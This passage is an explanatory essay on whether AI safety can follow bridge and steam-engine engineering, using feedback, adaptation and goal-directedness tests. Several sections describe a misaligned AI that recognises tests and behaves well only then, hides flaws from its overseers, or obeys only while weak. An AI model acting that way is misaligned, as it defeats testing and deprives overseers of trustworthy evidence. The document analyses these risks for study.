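# Adaptive but Non-Strategic Automated Systems: Where the Comparison with Passive Artifacts First Strains

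## The comparison between AI and passive artifacts

Adaptive but non-strategic automated systems are machines and programs that change what they do, or change the world they act in, without any model of the people who run them. Examples include programs that trade shares, recommender systems that pick the next video on a website, and flight controllers that retune themselves in the air. In an old argument about how safe AI is likely to be, some people compare it with bridges, engines or aircraft, which engineers made safe by building them, watching some fail and building better ones. Others answer that AI is a different kind of thing because it adapts or because it pursues goals. Adaptive but non-strategic systems lie somewhere between a bridge and the AI that alarms these critics, so they are useful for testing how far the comparison holds.

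### Practice before theory

Plenty of technology worked before anyone could say why. Without a theory of forces, Roman masons built arches that still stand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain only in the 1970s. The favorite example is the steam engine, which engineers first built in the 18th century and improved bit by bit. The laws of thermodynamics became apparent only after that long and confusing period of experiment (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

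Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, is in a similar position. Engineers can build the networks but cannot, for the most part, explain why they work as well as they do. In December 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi compared this situation to alchemy in a talk at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day, as Synced (2017) reported. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before the theory of flight and the computer before computer science. He argued that theorists like simple phenomena and don't take up complicated ones until they have practical importance. He likened criticizing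 engineers for running ahead of theory to criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later founded its theory.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect the same and have more evidence for it. They argue that a theory is already taking shape, and they too cite the steam engine and the airplane as precedents. They are confident partly because researchers can inspect a network's architecture, data, objective and update rule, and can record every weight at every step of an experiment. They think complexity is the obstacle.

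The claim that theory follows practice doesn't show that a technology is safe, because the technology could do great harm in the meantime. Steam boilers, for example, went on exploding for decades after Carnot. An argument for safety must add that people can find the failures one at a time, survive them and fix them. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker makes that claim outright in a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *nicholas decker in hell*. Decker compares AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, to aviation safety. There is "no grand theory of why airplanes crash", he writes. Metal fatigue brings down an airplane, the authorities mandate engine inspections, and that source of crashes goes away. Engineers can also act before a crash by testing in advance and building in redundancy. He expects AI to go the same way.

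### The bridge that looks for its own cracks

The clearest statement of the opposing view also uses a bridge. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an essay from late 2019, starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that keeping bridges up is part of building them, and that nobody treats it as a separate field. The essay then describes a hypothetical bridge that, if slightly botched, might "actively seek out security vulnerabilities" in itself, hide them from its engineers and wait until it could collapse all at once. An ordinary crack stays put while engineers repair it, but something that searches for cracks better than they do will respond to a repair by looking for a weakness elsewhere.

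The essay also discusses LeCun's claim, from a separate debate, that competent designers would have a way to add new terms to a system's objective once they saw bad behavior they had not foreseen. This policy is sensible for faults that stay the same until someone fixes them, but the essay argues that it is a poor one for a government computer network with an intruder already inside.

Alexander's answer to Decker is much the same. He asks whether Decker's method would work on Decker himself, and imagines him enslaved by slow-witted demons who beat him for every mistake and every attempt at escape. After some months of good behavior, they decide that they can safely make a million copies of him, each stronger than they are. But the beatings have only taught him to obey while he is weak, which is no guide to what he will do later. Alexander points out that airplanes do not band together to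 subvert a wind-tunnel test. He concludes only that AI belongs somewhere between airplanes and humans, and that nobody knows exactly where.

Both replies assume a system that has aims, pursues them well and knows enough about its overseers to work around them. Together these are strong assumptions, and popular versions of the argument don't separate them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said at Davos in January 2026 that AI is an agent rather than a tool. "It can learn and change by itself and make decisions by itself," he said, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, and he compared it to a knife that decides whether to cut salad or commit murder.

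Learning and deciding are different, and a system can respond to its surroundings without doing either in any interesting sense. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a thermostat responds to temperature under a rule that may never change. They find it hard to defend the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology, since adaptive control and learning from feedback both have long histories. If they are right, the comparison with bridges may have begun to fail decades ago, for much simpler machines than the ones Harari had in mind.

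### Five assumptions

It helps to spell out what a bridge engineer takes for granted. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist whose coworkers built missile guidance systems and space instruments, gives a good account of the practice. The engineers know exactly what the thing should do: a bridge must not fall, or sway beyond a stated amount under a stated load and wind. They know what conditions it will meet. They have models that run from the tolerances of the components up to the performance of the whole, and they check those models against a mass of measurements. Done well, this lets them be right the first time. The physicist's colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could not rehearse there, and the component worked. (It helped that the sun took no notice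 of it.)

We can draw five assumptions from this kind of practice. The list is this reference's own tool for analysis and has no official standing in engineering.

1. *Fixed behavior*: the thing acts in use as it did in testing. A bridge that held forty loaded trucks on the day of its load test will hold them next month.
2. *Independent surroundings*: they do not change in response to the thing. The wind over a strait blows no harder because someone has built a bridge there.
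3. *Additive safety*: safe parts make a safe whole. If every cable, girder and bolt can carry its share of the load with some margin, the span will stand.
4. *Outside operator*: the people in charge are not part of the loop. The official who closes a bridge in a gale is not one of the forces acting on it.
5. *Indifference to oversight*: the thing does not act differently because someone is watching it or may correct it. A cracked girder bends just as far with an inspector on the deck as without one.

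A passive artifact is a man-made object for which all five hold closely enough for engineering purposes. None of the five is strictly true even of a bridge. Steel rusts, and a new bridge leads people to make trips they would not otherwise have made. But these changes are usually slow, and engineers can manage them with inspections and generous load forecasts.

For AI, several of the assumptions are already in dispute. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) discusses safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify the claim that a system is safe enough to use. It contrasts aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze after certification, with AI systems that keep changing through retraining, new data and access to new tools. The contrast is real, but developers make many of those changes themselves, much as an owner might add a lane to a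 bridge, which is then no longer the bridge that passed the test. A controller that alters its own settings from one second to the next is a harder case, because nobody is there to order a new test when it changes.

The idea that safe parts add up to a safe system has long had problems. *When Openness Fails* (2025) draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system, and mentions the connection between a car's brake and its self-driving software. Each could pass its own tests and the car could still stop too late. Engineers also apply system safety to aircraft, and the approach does not require any part of the system to have goals.

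*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a small calculation to show how much test results depend on the assumption that an AI is indifferent to oversight. Suppose a company thinks its AI is equally likely to be safe or misaligned, where misaligned means that it prefers to do harm once in use. Suppose also that a misaligned AI would misbehave on 1 percent of tasks, at random. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so after a clean run the odds of misalignment drop below 1 in 20,000. This reassurance depends entirely on the fixed rate of 1 percent. A misaligned AI that can recognize a test, and behaves well whenever it does, is certain to pass. A clean run then provides no information, and the odds of misalignment remain even.

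IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes this ability to detect tests as increasingly prevalent in frontier AI. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organization METR, gave a similar account in Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). So indifference to oversight is already doubtful for the most advanced systems. But a system can respond to oversight without having goals of its own. One of the examples that Kovařík and colleagues give is the Volkswagen diesel, whose software detected emissions tests and switched the engine to a cleaner mode because its programmers wanted it to.

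### Feedback and loop gain

Independent surroundings and the outside operator are harder to judge from examples like these, because the answer depends on whether a system's output comes back to it. A feedback loop is an arrangement in which output affects later input. A microphone in front of its own loudspeaker creates one, because the loudspeaker plays the singer's voice and the microphone picks up some of that sound again. The audience may hear a slightly fuller voice or a howl, depending on the loop gain, which is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance.

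A single line of algebra covers the simplest case:

x(next) = b + g·x

Here x is the present level of the signal, b is a steady input from outside and g is the loop gain. If the signal settles, x(next) equals x, so x = b + g·x and therefore x = b/(1−g). Each trip around the loop multiplies the distance from that value by g, so the distance shrinks toward zero when g is between 0 and 1, but when g is above 1 it grows and the signal never settles. The table starts from x = 0 and keeps b at 1.

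| Trips round the loop | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 | g = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 4.10 | 6.11 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 6.51 | 15.94 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 9.95 | 1,164 |
| Eventually | settles at 2 | settles at 10 | grows without limit |

After two trips, the loops with gains of 0.9 and 1.1 look nearly alike, and a tester who stopped there might well pass both. Small changes in gain also have large effects near 1. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the final level from 10 to 100. A real loop stops growing when the amplifier reaches its maximum or the buyer runs out of money, and the equation describes only the period before that. The gain can also be negative, as when a thermostat or a steam-engine governor counteracts a disturbance. The signal then swings from one side of its resting value to the other, but still settles as long as g stays above −1.

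A system inside such a loop no longer has independent surroundings, since part of its input is its own earlier output. The loop also strains additive safety, the assumption that safe parts make a safe whole. A loop's gain is the product of the gains of its stages, so a stage that halves a signal and one that multiplies it by 2.2 form a loop with a gain of 1.1, in which the signal grows on each pass. Neither stage is faulty, and testing either one alone would not reveal the problem. The operator can also become part of the loop. If a band plays louder to hear itself over the singer, a sound engineer who responds by turning up the singer increases the loop gain, g.

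That equation contains no goal, and it contains no learning because b and g are constants. In theory, then, some of the assumptions can fail for something about as simple as a public-address system. We would have to examine actual machines to learn whether the assumptions fail in practice and whether those failures matter.

### Three cases between a bridge and an agent

Trading algorithms follow rules to buy and sell much faster than a person could. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour, while these programs reacted to prices that their own trades were helping to move.

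Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products people see, and learn from what they click. Simon and colleagues describe training data as samples from an unknown distribution. In a recommender system, that distribution shifts with the recommendations, because people can click only on what the system has shown them.

Adaptive flight controllers change their own settings as an aircraft's response to its controls varies with speed and altitude. The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew, carried one on the 1967 flight that killed its pilot, Michael Adams.

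These systems respond to prices, clicks or the motion of an aircraft, but none of them has a model of the people who could switch it off. They therefore separate adaptation from strategy, which the debate over whether AI is more like an airplane or a person conflates. They can show which of the five assumptions fails first as one moves from a bridge toward AI, and whether any fails before systems have goals. If all five hold until then, people who favor the aviation comparison can keep it for everything except goals. If some fail earlier, the comparison was already unreliable for machines that flew in the 1960s, and how engineers dealt with those machines is evidence about what might work for AI.

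## Feedback in machines and bridges without software

Feedback can make even steam engines and bridges unstable. James Watt fitted his engines with a feedback device from 1788, and some later versions of it made engines continually speed up and slow down. In June 2000 a new footbridge in London swayed so much under its first crowds that it closed after two days.

### How a governor works and why it hunts

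A steam engine speeds up when its load drops, for instance when a mill worker disconnects a loom. Watt's centrifugal governor counteracts such changes through negative feedback. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. When the engine runs faster, the balls swing outward and rise, and a linkage from the arms narrows the steam valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows. When the engine runs too slowly, the balls sink and the valve opens.

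However, the push comes late, because a heavy flywheel takes time to lose speed and the balls take time to move. When the engine has come back down to its proper speed, the balls are still too high and the valve is still too far closed, so the engine goes on slowing. Then the balls drop, the valve opens too far and the speed overshoots in the other direction. Enough friction in the governor makes each swing smaller than the one before, but with too little, the swings grow until the governor reaches the limits of its travel, a behavior engineers called hunting.

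By the middle of the 19th century, improvements in design had made governed engines less reliable, according to Sotomayor, Mello and Braga (2006) in *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation in the Watt Governor System*. Their analysis suggests how. For the engine to hold a steady speed, the following value must be greater than 1: the friction in the governor, times the inertia of the flywheel, times the amount by which a change of load alters the engine's speed, divided by the mass of a ball. Smoother bearings or heavier balls would lower this value. So would making the engine's speed less sensitive to its load, which is the purpose of a governor.

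### Maxwell's condition

By the 1860s some 75,000 governors were in use in Britain. In 1868, eighty years after Watt's device, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published a theory of their stability in *On Governors*. He treated the motion of a governed machine as a steady rotation plus a disturbance. The disturbance can grow or shrink, either steadily or while swinging back and forth, and a good governor allows only disturbances that shrink. He remarked that inventors generally focused on how their machines were supposed to act and overlooked the swings.

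He had a real case to work from, a governor that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built for electrical experiments, with adjustments that changed its power. As the adjustments made it regulate faster and faster, the governor eventually began to dance and the main shaft began to jerk.

The equations for Jenkin's machine lead to a cubic, which we can write as

s³ + as² + bs + c = 0

The coefficients a, b and c are positive and depend on the machine's masses, friction and brake. Each solution s represents a motion that changes over time as e^(st), so a disturbance dies away if s is negative. A pair of complex solutions represents an oscillation, which dies away only if their real part is negative. In modern notation, Maxwell's condition for this is ab > c.

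A cubic with positive coefficients has at least one negative real solution, say −p, so it factors into (s + p)(s² + qs + r). Multiplying out gives a = p + q, b = pq + r and c = pr, so ab − c = q(p² + b). Since p² + b is positive, ab is greater than c exactly when q is positive. The amplitude of any oscillation from the quadratic factor changes as e^(−qt/2), which shrinks when q is positive and grows when q is negative.

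Suppose that a is 3 and b is 6, so that ab is 18, and that we measure time in seconds.

| c | Factors | Each full swing compared with the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | (s + 2)(s² + s + 4) | about one-fifth as large |
| 18 | (s + 3)(s² + 6) | the same size |
| 40 | (s + 4)(s² − s + 10) | about 2.7 times as large |

In Jenkin's governor, c is proportional to the strength of the brake, meaning the resistance it adds for each unit the governor's moving part travels. Neither a nor b depends on the brake's strength, so the last row differs from the first only in having a brake five times as strong. The University of Stuttgart's *The LEGO Watt Governor* has two videos of a toy-brick model that show something similar. The arms keep pumping up and down in one video and settle in the other, and the only difference is the gain of the loop.

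Maxwell's remedy was to hang a weight from the governor in a viscous liquid. The liquid's drag raises both a and b without changing c.

Maxwell could not fully solve anything harder than a cubic. A governor that combined Jenkin's design with one by William Thomson, and that had already been built and used, gave him an equation of the fifth degree. He found two conditions necessary for its stability, which were the stability conditions of the two governors taken separately, but he couldn't show that they were sufficient. The general rule that Edward Routh published in 1877 implies that a combined governor can meet both conditions and still hunt.

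### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge is a shallow pedestrian suspension bridge, 333 meters long in three spans. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, by two engineers from Arup, the firm that designed the bridge's structure, describes the opening on June 10, 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed that day, with as many as 2,000 on the bridge at once. When large groups walked across, the deck swayed from side to side. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) reports maximum displacements of about 70 millimeters on the center span and 50 on the south span. The swaying died down when the crowd thinned or stopped walking. It also stopped growing beyond a certain point, because people could not walk properly and held on to the balustrades. The vertical movements stayed within the range the designers had predicted.

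Earlier reports had described sideways swaying under crowds, but none had measured the force that causes it. Arup therefore had volunteers walk on moving platforms in two university laboratories, and then on the bridge itself. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, reported that the sideways force from the walkers depended on the movement of the deck. The relationship was simple:

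F = k·V

F is the average sideways force per walker, V is the sideways velocity of the deck and k is a constant. In *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, a later paper from Arup, Low and Burnton propose 300 newtons per meter per second as a design value for k. A deck that moves sideways at 0.1 meters per second then receives a push of about 30 newtons from each person, roughly the weight of a three-kilogram bag.

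The direction of that push is the trouble. A damper resists motion with a force proportional to velocity. The walkers' force is also proportional to velocity, but it acts along with the motion, so each walker cancels a fixed amount of the bridge's own damping. At a critical number of walkers nothing is left. Low and Burnton give that number as

N = 4πζfM/(μk)

where ζ is the bridge's damping ratio, f is the frequency of the sway, M is the mass that takes part in it and μ allows for where on the deck people are walking. Below this number a sway dies away, and above it a sway grows. The actual crowd divided by the critical number is the ratio of the energy that walkers put in to the energy that damping takes out, and it plays the part of the loop gain g. Like g, it does not depend on how large the sway already is.

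David Newland, a Cambridge engineer who advised the trust that funded the bridge, describes the decisive test in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*. Arup added people to the north span in steps while they walked back and forth at a steady pace. The deck's acceleration rose slowly until there were 166 walkers, then increased so sharply that the engineers stopped the test. The span has room for about 700. Damping falls in proportion to the number of walkers, so 83 people would have removed half of it and 150 about nine-tenths. Arup's engineers warned in *Ingenia* that good performance under smaller crowds does not show how a bridge will behave at the critical number.

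Arup considered making the bridge stiffer. The effect can occur at any sideways frequency below about 1.3 swings per second, and the center span's lowest frequency was 0.49. Tripling a frequency takes nine times the stiffness, and more once the extra steel's weight is included. Arup added damping instead. It installed 37 viscous dampers, in which a moving part pushes through a fluid, and more than 50 tuned mass absorbers, which are sprung weights that move against the sway.

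The original damping was typically 1 percent or less of critical damping, the least damping that would keep a structure from swinging. According to Newland, Arup aimed for 15 to 20 percent in the sideways motions. Strogatz and colleagues give 0.75 percent for the original north span. Raising that to 15 percent would, by the formula, lift the critical number from 166 to about 3,300 people, nearly five times as many as the span can hold. On January 30, 2002, a crowd of 2,000 walked over the repaired bridge three times at different speeds, and the accelerations were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits.

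### Did the walkers have to fall into step?

Arup's explanation was that people find it more comfortable to walk in time with a swaying deck, so their pushes add up. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* turned this idea into a mathematical model in which the bridge is a weakly damped spring and each walker pushes it left and right in a regular cycle. Walkers each have a natural pace, but they shift their timing in response to the sway, at a rate proportional to its size. In small crowds, people walk out of step and their pushes mostly cancel. When the crowd reaches a critical number, wobble and synchrony appear together and strengthen each other.

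The model predicted sways of about 20 millimeters in the north-span test, matching what the engineers recorded before they stopped the test. It also explained why the crowd's force grew with the bridge's velocity. But Strogatz and colleagues described their equation for the walkers as much more tentative than the one for the bridge. They had no laboratory measurement of how strongly people adjust their timing, so they chose the value that reproduced the critical number of walkers seen on the bridge, which means the model's agreement with that number is not evidence for synchrony.

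Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that the bridge begins to sway before any pedestrians fall into step. If two people put a foot down at the same moment in mirror image, one pushes the deck left and the other pushes it right, and on a still deck the two forces cancel. If the deck moves left during the step, the leg pushing left tilts further from the vertical and pushes harder sideways, while the leg pushing right becomes more upright and pushes less. The net force is then to the left, the direction in which the deck is already moving. Neither person has changed step, and across a crowd the effect is, on average, negative damping.

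"Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation" reports simulations of three models of a crowd, including one whose walkers could not alter their timing. In all three, the sway began to grow rapidly at about the point where the crowd had canceled the bridge's damping. Even in the model most prone to synchrony, people fell into step only after the sway had begun. Evidence from real bridges also counts against the older account, in which walkers cause the sway by falling into step. Of about 30 bridges that have swayed under crowds, few have shown any sign of synchronized footsteps. Instruments on Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge recorded two sideways motions at once, neither of them at the average walking frequency, which is hard to explain if the crowd must be in step with the deck.

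The newer account, negative damping, simplifies legs to rigid struts, and its results vary a good deal with how people place their feet to keep their balance. At some combinations of walking pace and bridge frequency, walkers steady the bridge. An earlier study of one of the same models, which kept the crowd size fixed in each run, tended to support synchrony. But negative damping explains more of the bridges, so it better explains how a sway starts, though synchrony may still affect how large the sway becomes.

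Arup needed the value of k to size the dampers, and it could measure k without knowing why people pushed as they did.

### How far the two examples are passive

Both faults break the assumption that an artifact's surroundings are independent of it. Engineers normally treat the people on a bridge as an external load. John Macdonald, an engineer who co-wrote the 2021 paper, had already objected to this in the University of Bristol's *Why did the London Millennium Bridge 'wobble'?*. He said the motion of the bridge affects the force from the pedestrian, "rather than the ..." A governor also affects its surroundings, because it moves a valve that the engine's speed depends on.

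If we count the engine and governor as one machine, its surroundings are independent again, since fitting a governor to the engine does not change the looms in the mill. But additive safety then fails, because a sound engine and a sound governor can together make a machine that hunts. Additive safety also fails if we count the crowd as part of the bridge, since the deck was strong enough and the people were walking normally.

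The other three assumptions held. The bridge's stiffness and damping were the same in the tests as on opening day, so its behavior was fixed in the relevant sense. The people who closed it were not among the walkers and could stop the sway by keeping everyone off. Its sway did not lessen when engineers covered it in instruments. This mattered a great deal for the repair because it let Arup reproduce the fault on demand, measure it, and expect the measurement to remain valid once the dampers were in.

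No artifact is wholly passive, as rust already showed, and a term that applied to nothing would be useless. It therefore makes more sense to call an artifact passive over a stated range of use. The original north span was passive for practical purposes with 50 people on it but not with 170. With the dampers, it is passive for any crowd that fits on it. An argument that compares AI with bridges needs a similar limit, and in these two cases the limit depends on loop gain.

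Defenders of the comparison can rightly reply that ordinary theory and hardware fixed both faults. A weight in a viscous liquid steadied Jenkin's governor, and Low and Burnton's formula lets designers check a footbridge before construction. Ordinary engineering can clearly handle a machine whose only complication is feedback.

The lessons spread slowly. A German footbridge had swayed under a crowd of 300 to 400 by 1972, and demonstrators set a road bridge in Auckland swaying in 1975. According to Ingenia, such cases were not widely published, so practicing bridge engineers did not know of the problem. The swaying can also lead to deaths. Belykh and colleagues list a bridge in Cambodia that swayed under a crowd of more than 7,000 in 2010, which set off a panic, and 456 people died in the stampede.

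The repair in London also relied on k staying the same. If walkers had pushed harder against a deck with more damping, Arup could have learned little from the tests on the original bridge about how many dampers to install.

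## Feedback, adaptation, strategy and goals told apart

Four hypothetical pedestrians set out to cross a footbridge that sways. The first has always pushed sideways by reflex, in proportion to the sway. The second has crossed every day for a month and now places her feet differently in the same sway. The third steps softly while engineers are on the deck, because he expects them to close the bridge if it moves much. The fourth is on her way to St Paul's Cathedral, finds the bridge closed, and walks round by Blackfriars. If Arup had measured k on the first pedestrian, the value would have stayed accurate. A value measured on the second would have gone out of date, and one measured on the third would have been wrong from the start.

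These people illustrate fixed feedback, adaptation, strategy toward operators and goal-directedness, in that order. Each needs its own test, because a machine can have some of them without the others.

### Feedback and adaptation

We can test a system for feedback by overriding its output by hand and seeing whether its input changes. If we hold a thermostat's switch closed, the temperature it reads goes up. The feedback is fixed if the rule that turns input into output stays the same, as it does in a thermostat that always turns the boiler on below 20 degrees.

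An adaptive system changes the rule that determines its responses, or the numbers in that rule, based on what it measures. To test for this, we can give two identical copies different histories, wait for any temporary disturbance to die out, and then give both the same input. The system is adaptive if the copies respond differently and resetting their stored settings removes the difference. The reset condition rules out wear and damage. A car handles differently after a crash, but it has no stored setting that could be reset to undo the change.

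In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a simple machine that adapts, the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet, and each unit sent the others a current proportional to how far its magnet had turned. With some settings the magnets came to rest in the center and returned there when Ashby pushed them. With others they swung away from the center. This much is fixed feedback. But when a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the center, a stepping switch replaced some of that unit's settings with new ones, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept stepping until the magnet came back. The four switches had 25 positions each, which gave 390,625 combinations. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

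He compared it with an automatic pilot, which corrects a roll to the right by using the ailerons to roll the airplane left. If a mechanic connects the ailerons backward, the automatic pilot makes every roll worse and goes on doing so to the end. A homeostat in its place would also start by making the roll worse. Once the roll was large enough to trip the switches, though, it would try one random setting after another until the airplane leveled out. (One would want some altitude.)

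If we count the positions of the switches as part of the homeostat's state, a single unchanging rule governs the whole machine. The rule seems to change only when we watch the magnets alone. The same is true of any adaptive system, since something has to govern how it adapts. Whether a system is adaptive therefore depends on which quantities we call settings and which we call signals. Engineers seldom find this hard to decide in practice, because the settings are the numbers that a designer would otherwise have fixed before delivery. We also take these numbers for granted when we test an ordinary machine.

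### Strategy toward operators

An operator is a person or organization that can inspect, correct or switch off a system. The system is strategic toward its operators if it chooses actions by predicting how they will respond. One can test for this by changing only how the operators will respond, telling the system about the change, and checking whether it acts differently *before* it has experienced the new response.

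The homeostat could adapt to its operator's corrections, but it could not respond before he made them. Ashby once trained it by hand. Whenever one magnet moved the same way as its neighbor, he forced a third magnet past its limit, which made the switches step. After two such corrections, the neighbor moved the opposite way, as he wanted. The machine responded to him only through the displaced magnet. If Ashby had decided on a new rule, nothing in the homeostat would have changed until he enforced it.

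The Volkswagen diesel is non-strategic for a different reason. Its software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode, but it did not predict how regulators would respond to the results, so it would still have switched if regulators had started fining clean cars.

The word "model" can also mislead here. Conant and Ashby (1970) proved that, under broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that their structures match. In this sense a good enough thermostat contains a model of the room, and a program that somehow kept its operators from interfering might contain a model of them. Strategy also requires the system to be able to use its model to predict the response to an action it has not yet taken. A homeostat that has settled may match its surroundings very well, but it found the match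 by trying alternatives at random.

### Accounts of having a goal

A system is goal-directed if its actions are best explained by an outcome it pursues, so that it changes its means when circumstances change. Strategy requires some kind of goal, because predicting the operators' response is useful only if the system favors one response over another. But it is possible to pursue a goal without strategy, as the woman on her way to St Paul's shows. A researcher can tell the two apart by blocking the usual route to the outcome, while leaving the operators' plans unchanged, and seeing whether the system finds another route. Most researchers would accept a test like this, but they disagree about what counts as passing.

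The oldest account here, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), identifies purpose with feedback. It calls behavior purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition. A clock isn't purposeful, although someone designed it for a purpose, because its hands are not moving toward any particular final state. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful. It uses signals from the target to detect how far off course it is, and steers to reduce the error. This is negative feedback, the same principle as in Watt's governor. Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that it can also make a machine hunt, or swing back and forth around its target, as a governor can. They compared such a machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

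They were less clear about whether purpose requires feedback. They wrote that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require it, yet their classification includes purposeful behavior without feedback, such as the strike of a snake, which is too quick for the snake to correct. They also distinguished predictive behavior from non-predictive behavior. An amoeba follows a source as it moves, while a cat runs toward where the mouse will be.

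The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways an observer can predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, the observer traces currents through its circuits. From the design stance, the observer reads the program and assumes that it runs as written. From the intentional stance, the observer credits the computer with goals and information and works out the most rational move. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict by reading the code, so an opponent had little choice but to use the intentional stance.

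Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, goes further and argues that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in bulk really does have beliefs and desires. He answers the objection that anything would then qualify by requiring that the beliefs and desires give us predictions we did not already have. A lectern behaves as if it believed it stood at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put.

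Dennett treats the thermostat as a degenerate case that barely qualifies as a believer. We can say it wants the room at a certain temperature, but the same device would regulate the water in a tank if we wired it to a float and a valve, so its "belief" is hardly about rooms. We could enable it to see when occupants shiver, give it some knowledge of geography, and have it buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition would leave fewer other jobs it could do unchanged and make it more reasonable to talk of its beliefs about this room.

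*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the stricter condition that an explanation by goals must unify a range of behavior that no single mechanism covers. An animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and these behaviors probably have nothing in common physiologically that they don't also share with behavior unrelated to food. An ordinary thermostat fails this condition because one strip of metal and one switch account for everything it does.

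### Changing the world, and keeping score

Dennett's approach leaves much to the observer's judgment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) replaces that judgment with an experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that perfectly blocks a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not be bigger if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is one, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become harder to please.

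Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is ice on the floor, and one time in four the mouse slips the opposite way from the way it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, 0.30. Now move the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse find out over repeated trials. The two numbers change places, and a mouse that is after cheese starts to go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays put and the ice gets so slippery that it slips three times in four.

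The experiment can also separate ends from means. Suppose that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether the cheese arrives. The mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

This is a stricter condition than adaptation. A dictation program that learns its owner's accent is adaptive, but it would learn the same accent whatever effect its transcripts had.

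MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree instead of a yes or no, and they went back to Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing as far as it helps us predict. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG = max over m of the average of Σ [log m(action | situation) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, so 1/n is the probability of each under a blind guess. Each m is a model of how something with a given goal would behave at one level of competence. The model is as random as that level allows, so it adds no assumptions beyond the goal. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average over what it actually does. The score is therefore how much better than chance the goal predicts the system's behavior, at the level of competence that fits best.

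Take a mouse that can see the cheese and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. For a single decision, the models give each action a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected value and β sets the competence. At β = log 2 the weights are 2 and ½, so the model goes toward the cheese with probability 2/2.5, or 0.8, which fits this mouse exactly. The average log probability is then

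0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

against log ½ = −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most that one decision between two actions can give, and a mouse that wanders at random scores 0.

When the goal is unknown, the measure takes the highest score across a family of possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure with known and unknown goals in a small simulated world with a cliff, wind and a goal region, which they widened from one square to four. With the wider region, the best policy's score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal than the official one described it better.

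### Seven cases

The table applies all these tests to the same systems. The selling rule is a program that sells shares whenever the price has just fallen. The self-tuning controller is an adaptive flight controller. The recommender keeps learning from clicks, and the pricing program tries different prices and keeps the profitable ones. The chess program searches ahead but does not learn between games. The language-model agent is a language model that works through a task step by step with tools such as a browser.

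| System | Feedback | Adapts in use | Strategic toward operators | Purpose (1943) | Intentional stance helps | Agent (2022) | MEG (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | Yes | Barely | No | High for room temperature |
| Selling rule | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Depends on the target |
| Self-tuning controller | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A little | Yes, for changes it can retune to | High for obeying the pilot's commands |
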